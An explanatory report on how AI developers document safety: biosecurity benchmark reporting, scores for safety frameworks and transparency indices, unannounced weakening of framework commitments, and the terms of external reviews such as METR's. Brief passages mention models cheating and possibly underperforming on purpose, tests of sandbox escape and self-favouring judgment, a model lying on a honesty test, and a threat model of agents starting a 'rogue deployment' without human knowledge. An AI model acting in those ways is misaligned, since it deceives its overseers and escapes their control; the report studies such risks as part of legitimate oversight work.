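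*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from the spring of 2025. In most cases two of the researchers scored each test separately, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automatic ones, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

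Eight of the 23 criteria were met in full by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, describing in full how the testers drew out the model's ability, and stating what result would have changed the conclusion. On their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

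The companies also had different strengths. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google DeepMind gave the margin of error for its score, which the other two did not. But it left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's chart of six tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned out to be ahead of the experts on three and plausibly level with them on the rest. The original chart showed only that it was better than earlier Gemini models. (On the virology test, the experts had answered a harder version than the model, so that comparison flatters Gemini.)

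The format of a test's questions can change how two models compare. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests that o3 was no better at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

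A simplified calculation shows how the harder format can reveal a difference. Suppose that each question has five statements, and that the model judges each one independently and gets credit only if it judges all five correctly. If it is right about a single statement with probability *a*, its expected score is

$$a^5$$

An *a* of 0.81 gives a score of 35%, and an *a* of 0.85 gives 44%. A gain of four percentage points on each statement becomes a gain of nine points on the test, because a mistake on any one statement makes the whole question wrong. The real test does not follow these assumptions exactly, but any test that requires several correct judgments per question will tend to magnify small differences.

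Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their limit, so that better models no longer scored higher. A limit of 59% would be surprisingly low, and the tie may partly be due to chance. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. In any case, readers of OpenAI's report could not tell that o3 had improved.

OpenAI disclosed which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. For another test, ProtocolQA, OpenAI explained that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. But a non-specialist reader would not know that the choice of format mattered.

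No later study appears to have repeated the comparison, so it is hard to tell whether reporting has improved since then. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, but they examined only three, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. Cards have grown longer, but at least one of the seven unmet criteria is still a problem. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second biological threshold, but complains that readers still need to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

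A new study would also need a broader standard, because the first version of STREAM covers only sets of test questions. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 also describes an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, although no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This is arguably more informative than a multiple-choice score, but a study based on the current STREAM criteria would not cover it.

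### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much each safety framework commits its company to do. They based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them among four equally weighted areas. They scored every company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, which produced 780 scores. A company that wrote "we may consider" a measure earned less than one that wrote "we will". One researcher proposed the scores for each area, and two others checked all of them for consistency.

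| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
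| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The scores for separate areas are more informative than the totals. For instance, xAI did as well as Google DeepMind at identifying and analyzing risks, but scored only 5% for describing what it would do about them. Governance had the largest gap between the typical company and the best practice, so a company could improve most easily there by copying arrangements a competitor had already adopted.

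Stelling and colleagues deliberately scored the companies against an ambitious standard, drawn from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so a low total does not mean that a company falls equally far short of what could reasonably be expected. They estimate that a company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would reach 54%. This may be slightly too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select any that were too generous. The estimate also assumes that one company could combine all these practices.

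The study has other limits. It checks whether a framework contains a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well with a threshold set too high to be useful. Because the scores depend on judgment, the one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI means little. SaferAI, the organization behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score. Anthropic replaced the version they scored with a new one in February 2026, so the ranking is out of date for at least one company.

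Other scorers have rated the same developers differently. In the study, Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, whereas other assessments also counted safety research and model cards. Meta described in more detail how its models could lead to a catastrophe and how it would monitor them after release.

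### What a transparency index measures

A transparency index scores how much a developer discloses against a list of items. It does not measure how safe the developer's models are, and the score depends heavily on what is on the list. For example, two indices from December 2025 differ by 66 points in their scores for xAI.

Mamirov and colleagues rated xAI's documentation among the most complete, at about 80%, along with Microsoft's and Anthropic's. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave xAI 14 out of 100, tying it with Midjourney, an image-generator developer, for last place among 13 companies. Both figures are correct as reported, but they measure different things.

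Much of the gap comes from what each list covers. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, and only 20% to training data, hardware, software and energy use. A company could therefore score 80% while disclosing nothing about those last four subjects. Wan and colleagues used 100 items worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as its data, computing power and cost, and 36 concern its use and oversight after release. Only 14 cover the model's capabilities, its risks and the measures that reduce them. Stanford HAI reports that xAI, which scored 14 points, shared nothing about its model's risks or how it reduced them, so at least some of its points came from other items.

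The indices probably also scored different models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the xAI model in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the later card for Grok 4.1, which has sections on refusals and dual-use risks. They do not specify which Grok models the 80% covers. If xAI published its first substantial safety results between the two releases, both indices could be accurate for the models they scored.

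The methods differ too. Mamirov and colleagues used software to search the web for each item, then had three language models vote on whether the information was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. But they do not report how often the language models agreed with a human reader, and their text refers to 23 items while their table lists 36. Wan and colleagues also searched with AI agents, but people reviewed everything the agents found, and the companies could respond. Their figure is therefore more reliable, though it concerns an older model. xAI's latest card is a better source than either score for what the company discloses about safety.

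Changes to an index's list of items also make its scores hard to compare over time. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but 55 of the 100 items were new and only nine stayed the same. Wan and colleagues also made some items stricter. Every company supplied its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile the information for six companies, and companies that wrote their own reports tended to score considerably higher. Some of the decline did reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

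IBM scored 95 points on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history, and was the only company that described its training data well enough for others to replicate it. Yet neither METR nor Stelling and colleagues included IBM among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks they compared. A company can be very open about how it builds and sells its models without publishing a policy on catastrophic risk.

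Other indices concentrate on what happens after release. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a review by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, which tracked the progress of 13 providers using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The review's subjects include how people use the models, the models' effects on society, incidents and policy violations, which a card written before release cannot cover.

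### The disclosure penalty

Most readers do not use an index and are more likely to notice the faults a company reports, which puts the most open companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each have 20 faults. One developer runs 400 tests and reports 16 faults, while the other runs 50 tests and reports four. A newspaper that counts faults will make the first model look four times as bad. Dividing by the number of tests reverses the order, with faults in 4% of the first developer's tests and 8% of the second's, but this comparison is fair only if the tests were similar.

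In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety items for only one of 30 agents, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Claude Code was also one of eight agents with known incidents or security concerns. The agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI was not among those eight, but Staufer and colleagues found information on only one of its safety items. A buyer who simply avoided agents with known problems would choose Moonshot's agent over Claude Code, despite having much less information about its safety.

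A record of known incidents is one of the eight safety items, so an incident can raise an agent's transparency score while making the agent look less safe.

No one seems to have measured how strongly this penalty discourages disclosure, but Wan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of their index, and the researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies would behave this way if embarrassing disclosures hurt them more than a good score helped them, although ordinary secrecy about training methods would have the same effect.

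The penalty for disclosing problems may also depend on who the customers are. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A bank choosing a model can ask detailed questions and may distrust a supplier that cannot answer them, whereas a member of the public may see only a headline about what went wrong.

### Common formats and the case for variety

A common format would reduce the penalty. If every developer had to report the same core tests, a company could not look safer by leaving one out, and an empty field would be easy to see. It would also help with the virology problem, because readers could compare scores from a single agreed version of a test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the purpose of each evaluation and document the data, measures and procedures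 behind it. None of this would require a company to reveal how it trains its models.

Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 fields, including intended use, the exact names of the main benchmarks, the general types of training data and known areas of risk. They want developers to publish these fields in a form that software can read, so that regulators and researchers can compare hundreds of models without searching through PDFs.

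One objection to a standard template is that nobody knows yet what the best format is. Reed and colleagues found that each of the three reports had useful details that the others lacked, and Stelling and colleagues found that the best practices of twelve companies together far exceeded those of any one company. If all of them had used the same template from the beginning, there might have been fewer good ideas to copy. A fixed template could also miss new dangers. Mowshowitz's review of the Mythos 5.2 card describes tests of whether the model escapes from its sandbox, favors itself when judging work or publishes harmful software packages. Few people would have thought to include these tests in a standard form several years ago.

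Templates also take time to fill in, and companies may learn to satisfy them without telling readers much. *EvalCards* (2025), another proposal for standard reporting, recommends that researchers measure how much work a format creates and whether readers can use it to find the conditions of a test or recognize an unsupported claim. Mamirov and colleagues admit that their scoring system could lead companies to concentrate on the sections worth the most points.

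Developers can already choose among several shared formats, including STREAM, EvalCards and the Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues. The last two have almost the same name and were published within about seven months of each other. If each company adopts a different format, readers will be little better off than before.

The case for variety is strongest for new kinds of tests, where a company may need to experiment before anyone knows what to report. It is much weaker for basic facts, such as which version of a model the developer tested, how many questions it used, how human experts performed, and whether a blank means that it did not run the test. A short set of required fields could cover these, and developers could use the rest of the card for whatever they have learned to test since the last one.

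## Commitments that change between versions

Companies also revise their safety frameworks, so each version is evidence only of the position its developer held while that version was in force. Zhu counts nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Someone who quotes a promise from one of them has to check the latest version to see whether Anthropic still makes it, and compare the two texts to see whether it has become weaker. They usually need the company's own account of the revision to find out why it changed.

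### A threshold that lost its number

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a threshold for models that speed up AI research. The company changed the threshold's wording between version 2.0, published in February 2025, and version 3.0, published in September 2025.

| Part of the threshold | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has to do | "Can or has been used to accelerate AI development" | "Has been used to accelerate AI development" |
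| How much faster progress must become | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" | "substantially accelerating" |
| Compared with what | "2020-2024 rates" | "historical rates" |

Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could speed up progress that much, even if nobody had yet used it to do so. Now the speed-up must already have happened, so the warning comes later, but the new condition is easier to check because Google can look at the pace of its own research instead of estimating what a model could do.

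The second change removed the only number. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the pace of progress, so METR had a figure to compare with the company's data, a comparison nobody could make with the word "substantially".

The third change removed the dates, so it is unclear which period "historical" refers to. Suppose AI progress ran at a rate of 1 from 2020 to 2024 and 1.5 in the next two years. Doubling the 2020-2024 rate means reaching 2, but doubling the rate of the last two years means reaching 3. If "historical" refers to a longer and slower period, the threshold could be lower than before.

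Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions of these levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The post did not mention that this definition had lost its number and its dates. The list of past versions at the end of the new framework gives only their publication dates. The post did say that the company had strengthened the framework by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending some safety reviews to large internal deployments.

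Removing the word "can" and the dates changes the rule itself, although Google could fairly reply that the number "2x" was only ever an example. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, has the same wording.

### What Zhu counted

In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu measured how often companies leave changes like these out of their accounts of a revision. Zhu collected every public version that could still be found of twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions, including commitments that appeared only in the later version.

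A commitment is any statement in which the company commits itself to a practice, whether it uses "must" or only "may". Zhu recorded whether the company had kept each one, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it, moved it to another document or added it. A change was material if it altered at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
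- how much the company will disclose
- what happens as a result

Zhu then counted a change as announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For example, the changelog in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* records a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." Under the 2025 version, Meta would not release a model that reached its High level of risk, but v2 allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough.

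A change was partially announced if the company named the subject without saying how it had changed. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Its changelog refers to "adjusting the update cadence", which could mean more or fewer discussions.

A change was silent if the account did not point to it at all. In its first framework, OpenAI committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The second version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the difference in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

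Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account from the company, and together they contained 392 material changes. Zhu classified 140 as announced (*A*), 134 as partially announced (*P*) and 118 as silent (*S*). The strict rate counts a partial announcement as silence, and the lenient rate does not:

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{A + P + S} = \frac{118 + 134}{392} = \frac{252}{392} \approx 64\%$$

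$$\text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{A + P + S} = \frac{118}{392} \approx 30\%$$

Zhu also found that companies materially altered 306 existing commitments across all twelve pairs, and that 230 of these changes (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks as a whole did not necessarily become weaker. If each addition counts as an improvement, improvements slightly outnumber the other changes, by 249 to 230. However, a simple count treats all commitments as equally important, including promises as different as pausing development and holding a meeting.

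Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). For example, when Google DeepMind released version 3.1, which mostly improved its framework, it fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings but none of the six weakenings.

### Four kinds of account

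Some companies explain their revisions with a redline, which is a copy of the text with every edit marked. Others publish an itemised changelog listing each change separately, or a narrative account describing the revision in prose. Some publish no explanation.

| Type of account | Example | Silent under the strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Redline | Anthropic, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 0% |
| Itemised changelog | OpenAI, first to second version | 57% |
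| Narrative | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 75% |
| None | xAI, every revision | No account to compare |

The redline scores 0% by definition because it marks every change. Zhu traced this revision in full to see what the redline added, and found five material changes, two of which Anthropic's written explanations left at least partly unclear. But a redline does not show which edits matter, and it does not always show whether they strengthen or weaken a commitment. Zhu classified four of the five changes as weakenings, while Anthropic (2026), on its Responsible Scaling Policy page, described the revision's two main edits as clarifications that did not significantly change the substance.

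Even a change that a company discloses in full can be hard to interpret. Anthropic required a set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for more dangerous models. In May 2025 it edited a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard was no longer meant to stop sophisticated insiders. It published a redline of the edit, called it a minor revision, and activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month. Readers could see exactly what had changed, but they could not tell whether Anthropic had corrected an unrealistic standard or weakened it in order to meet it.

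Readers have to find the changes in xAI's safety framework themselves. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions from 2025 and found that the company had dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the August version committed xAI not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with general criteria for acceptable risk, and Zhu found no explanation from the company for the change.

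### How far to trust the figures

Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the codebook and had a hypothesis about the results. Claude models helped with the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. The later reliability checks also used Claude models, which may share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that other people would code the changes the same way.

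Claude models were therefore judging the documents of the company that made them. Leaving Anthropic out makes little difference to the main result. The strict rate for the other companies is 66% (150 of 227), and 67% of the changes to existing commitments are still weakenings, removals or relocations. Under the lenient reading, Anthropic does better than the others, with 24% of its changes silent compared with 35%. Bias toward Anthropic in the models' judgments could explain this difference, but so could the length of Anthropic's accounts, which were by far the longest.

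The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but not on whether the company had announced it. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On a sample of fifty entries, two further Claude models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's final codes on materiality, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on announcement, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Almost all the disagreement was about whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

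It can be hard to judge whether a change weakens a commitment. The first version of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The second let two senior executives approve interim measures instead, provided the measures gave the same level of assurance. In its announcement, quoted in the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company spoke of "maintaining our commitment" not to proceed without adequate safeguards. Zhu recorded the change as a silent weakening, though Anthropic could reasonably answer that measures giving equal assurance do not weaken the commitment.

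The lenient rate is the least stable figure. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the entries on which the coders disagreed, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate also depends on how finely Zhu divides a document. It falls to 49% if all the changes in a section count as one change, which is treated as announced if any of them was. It is safer to conclude that companies' accounts fail to identify between half and two-thirds of material changes than to rely on 64%.

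The finding that companies weaken existing commitments more often than they strengthen them holds up better. The share of changes that weaken a commitment stays between 67% and 78% whichever company Zhu leaves out. The method may explain part of this result, because Zhu put "we will" and plain descriptions of current practice at the top of the scale of obligation. A commitment that starts there can't move any higher on that scale, though a company can still strengthen it by widening its scope or lowering its threshold.

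The claim that companies hide weakenings more than strengthenings has less support. The difference almost disappears under the lenient reading, at 33% and 30%. Companies were about equally likely to mention the subject of either kind of change, but less likely to make the direction clear when they had weakened something. The strict difference appears in seven of the eight pairs. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, at least seven would show this difference only about 3.5% of the time. But some of those pairs contain only two to four strengthenings.

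The study is too small to show whether a changelog is better than a narrative account. The rates were 61% and 70%, but with only eight pairs, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. Zhu also had no other industry for comparison, so the figures don't show whether AI companies explain their revisions worse than banks or drug manufacturers do.

None of this shows that anyone meant to hide a change. The people who write a changelog may think in themes and miss changes to individual commitments, or they may be keener to describe what they have added. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public text.

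### Why Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause

The most widely discussed revision is to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 2.2 (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development as needed if Anthropic had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic now separates its own plans from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

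Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds were ambiguous, because models could pass quick tests of biological knowledge but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards it would eventually need were ones no company could put in place alone. It quoted a judgment by the research organization RAND that the strongest level of protection against the theft of a model's weights was "currently not possible".

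Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, he argues that a rigid commitment can force a company into a bad decision if the company guesses wrong about the future. He doesn't think Anthropic should slow down alone while others continue. He also notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it was responsible for giving many people the impression that it was bound by it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, pointed more openly to competition. Gallagher reports that Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

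Another of Karnofsky's reasons, quoted by Gallagher, is that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. If crossing a threshold would force a company to stop, its staff have a strong motive to find that the model is still below it. A stricter commitment can therefore make the test results in a system card less reliable, unless somebody outside the company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

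Critics can accept all of this and still object that Anthropic weakened the policy just as it was about to become burdensome. Gallagher argues that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more favorable. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Although the revision removed a promise about what Anthropic would do, it also introduced regular risk reports, which gave readers much more information about what the company had done. In these reports, Anthropic later disclosed the failure of its filters on contractor platforms.

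Anthropic announced that it was dropping the commitment to pause, but it disclosed the rest of the revision less completely. The revision was the largest it had made and came without a redline. Zhu found that Anthropic did not announce 27 of the 86 material changes and only partially announced another 31. One of the unannounced changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

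Other frameworks also let developers take rivals into account. The second version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, and the changelog mentions this. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider whether a rival's public model is already as capable and less well protected.

### Changes without a new version number

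Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same label. Most of the replacements differed only in small ways, such as the spelling of a surname. Both material changes were in version 1.1 of Meta's framework. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available, but the replacement covered only models that would exceed them. Meta also changed the condition under which it would hold back a model, from one about a catastrophic outcome to one about a threat scenario. The first change could have suited a company catching up with its rivals, although nothing in the record shows why Meta made it.

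Companies also edit their announcements after publishing them. Google DeepMind's September 2025 post now includes a section on version 3.1 and a notice that the company updated the page in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judges the new version an improvement overall but notes that it was the first version released without a press release. Anyone who cites the post as evidence of what the company said in September 2025 has to leave out the later section.

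Earlier versions of a framework sometimes become unavailable. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog covering four versions, but when Zhu looked for the first three, they were no longer on the site that hosts the document. Readers therefore could not check the changelog against the earlier text.

Zhu excluded system cards, so there is no similar figure for how often companies change them without notice. When Anthropic corrects a wrongly labeled score, the card becomes a more accurate record of the test, whereas a new threshold in a framework changes what the company has to do. Anthropic and OpenAI have added dated logs of changes to some cards, which let readers tell corrections from new results, but readers need a saved copy of the original to confirm that a log is complete.

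Watchtower, a public tracker run by the nonprofit Midas Project, records apparent violations of AI companies' policies and edits to those policies, including unannounced ones. Such a list can't show how common the problem is, which Zhu's study tries to estimate, but it can include cases that a comparison of texts would miss.

Gallagher reports that in February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, without updating its safety documents. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for a new risk assessment after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that Google had also run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which Gallagher takes as a sign that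 Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If she is right, people used that model for seven days while the only published safety results were for its predecessor.

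## What external review adds

Zhu and Gallagher found most of these discrepancies by comparing public documents and statements. That method cannot show whether a company monitors its models as well as it says, or whether a model is as safe as its card suggests. Someone outside the company has to test the model or see internal records to check those claims. Such reviews are now fairly common. METR's list of its own work includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, as well as tests of models and monitoring systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

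### Four kinds of check

In the simplest kind of external review, a reviewer reads a company's risk report and asks whether its conclusion follows from its evidence. This mainly tests what the developer says. Jurkovic and colleagues did a review of this kind in October 2026, which they call "relatively lightweight".

Independent testing is better evidence about a model than self-reporting, because an outsider who picks the tests and settings has less reason to favor a particular result. But the tests reveal little about how the company behaves, and they can be misleading if the model deliberately performs badly. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to check for this problem by reviewing the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist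 made METR more confident in the results, so the testing still depended partly on the company's own statements.

Assessment with inside access is the best way to find out what a company knows and does. It can also uncover weaknesses that the company could not have disclosed in a system card because it did not know about them. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI.

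An investigation after an incident can address all three questions, but only for one event. Investigators can compare the company's public account with its records and try to work out why the model acted as it did. But they can't start until somebody notices the incident, and a dramatic failure may not be typical of the model's behavior.

### What readers need to know about a review

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for judging evaluation reports. They reviewed 25 earlier papers and identified six features that a report should describe, then scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025. For each feature, a report received 2 points for a full description, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none.

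| Feature | What the report should tell readers | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the evaluators tested and for what purpose | 1.25 |
| Method | How they tested it and what the scores mean | 1.15 |
| Review | Whether anyone else checked the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |
| Identity | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access | What they could see, and how much time, money and computing power they had | 0.35 |
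| Integrity | Who chose the evaluators and who paid them | 0.15 |

The reports were weakest on the features that matter most for judging independence. Thirteen of the 20 received no points for access, and none received full marks. Only three received any points for integrity, all written by developers about their own models, while the seven reports by outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), received none.

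These scores measure reporting, not the quality of the work. A report could receive full marks for independent review even if there had been none, as long as it stated this and explained why. The survey is also more than a year old, and METR's recent reviews describe their terms in much more detail.

An evaluator who has a few days with the public version of a model may miss an ability that someone with a month and a version without safeguards would find. A company that pays its reviewer, or can choose among several, may end up with a lenient one. Readers also need to know whether the company could veto the review or redact parts of it.

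A company's veto over reports doesn't necessarily make the favorable ones less reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a reviewer writes favorable reports on 20% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones. Of the 830 favorable reports, 20 would be about dangerous models, so a favorable report reduces the estimated chance of danger from 10% to about 2.4%. If companies vetoed every unfavorable report, the same 830 would still appear and be just as informative.

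An unfavorable report would have warned readers, raising the estimated chance of danger to 47%. With the veto, they see no report, and if only half the models were reviewed, its absence raises the estimate to only about 15%.

A reviewer's wish to keep its access does affect the favorable reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it led the reviewer to write favorably about 50% of dangerous models instead of 20%. The estimated chance that a model is dangerous after a favorable report would then be 5.8%. This is why removing a veto solves only part of the problem.

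### How the terms changed in 2026

METR's agreements with AI companies gave it more freedom during 2026, though not in a steady progression. The table compares five of them.

| Review | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | The model, its reasoning and answers to a checklist | Approve or block METR's account |
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and unpublished information | Withdraw silently, or redact its own information, but not block the report |
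| Anthropic's misalignment chapter, October 2026 | The internal version of one report | Veto or redact the review |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, staff and a private version of the risk report | Redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Internal tools, at roughly the level of an employee | Redact certain categories of information, but not veto |

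The GPT-5 case shows that the right to approve a report may have little effect on its findings. Sato, a METR researcher, listed what METR had redacted, including details of the checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said that none of it affected METR's conclusions, but readers could not check this.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that is the clearest example of a similar arrangement across companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it very hard to stop.

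None of the four companies could block the report, but METR acknowledges that the pilot had limits. A company could drop out at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

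On October 14, METR published its approach to risk assessment. Its November assessment explains that this approach allows METR to say whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic announced the embedded team on October 15. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

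*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the announcement, describes the terms in more detail. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but it cannot reveal the redacted content.

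The narrow categories for redaction are an improvement on paper, but they did not apply to METR's two reports of November 5. METR states in both that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and Anthropic used that right heavily. The first major report under the new terms will be a better test of how much they limit redaction. A category as broad as model design could still cover a great deal, depending on how Anthropic interprets it.

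EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Companies also have some reason to be careful about whom they let in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

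### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

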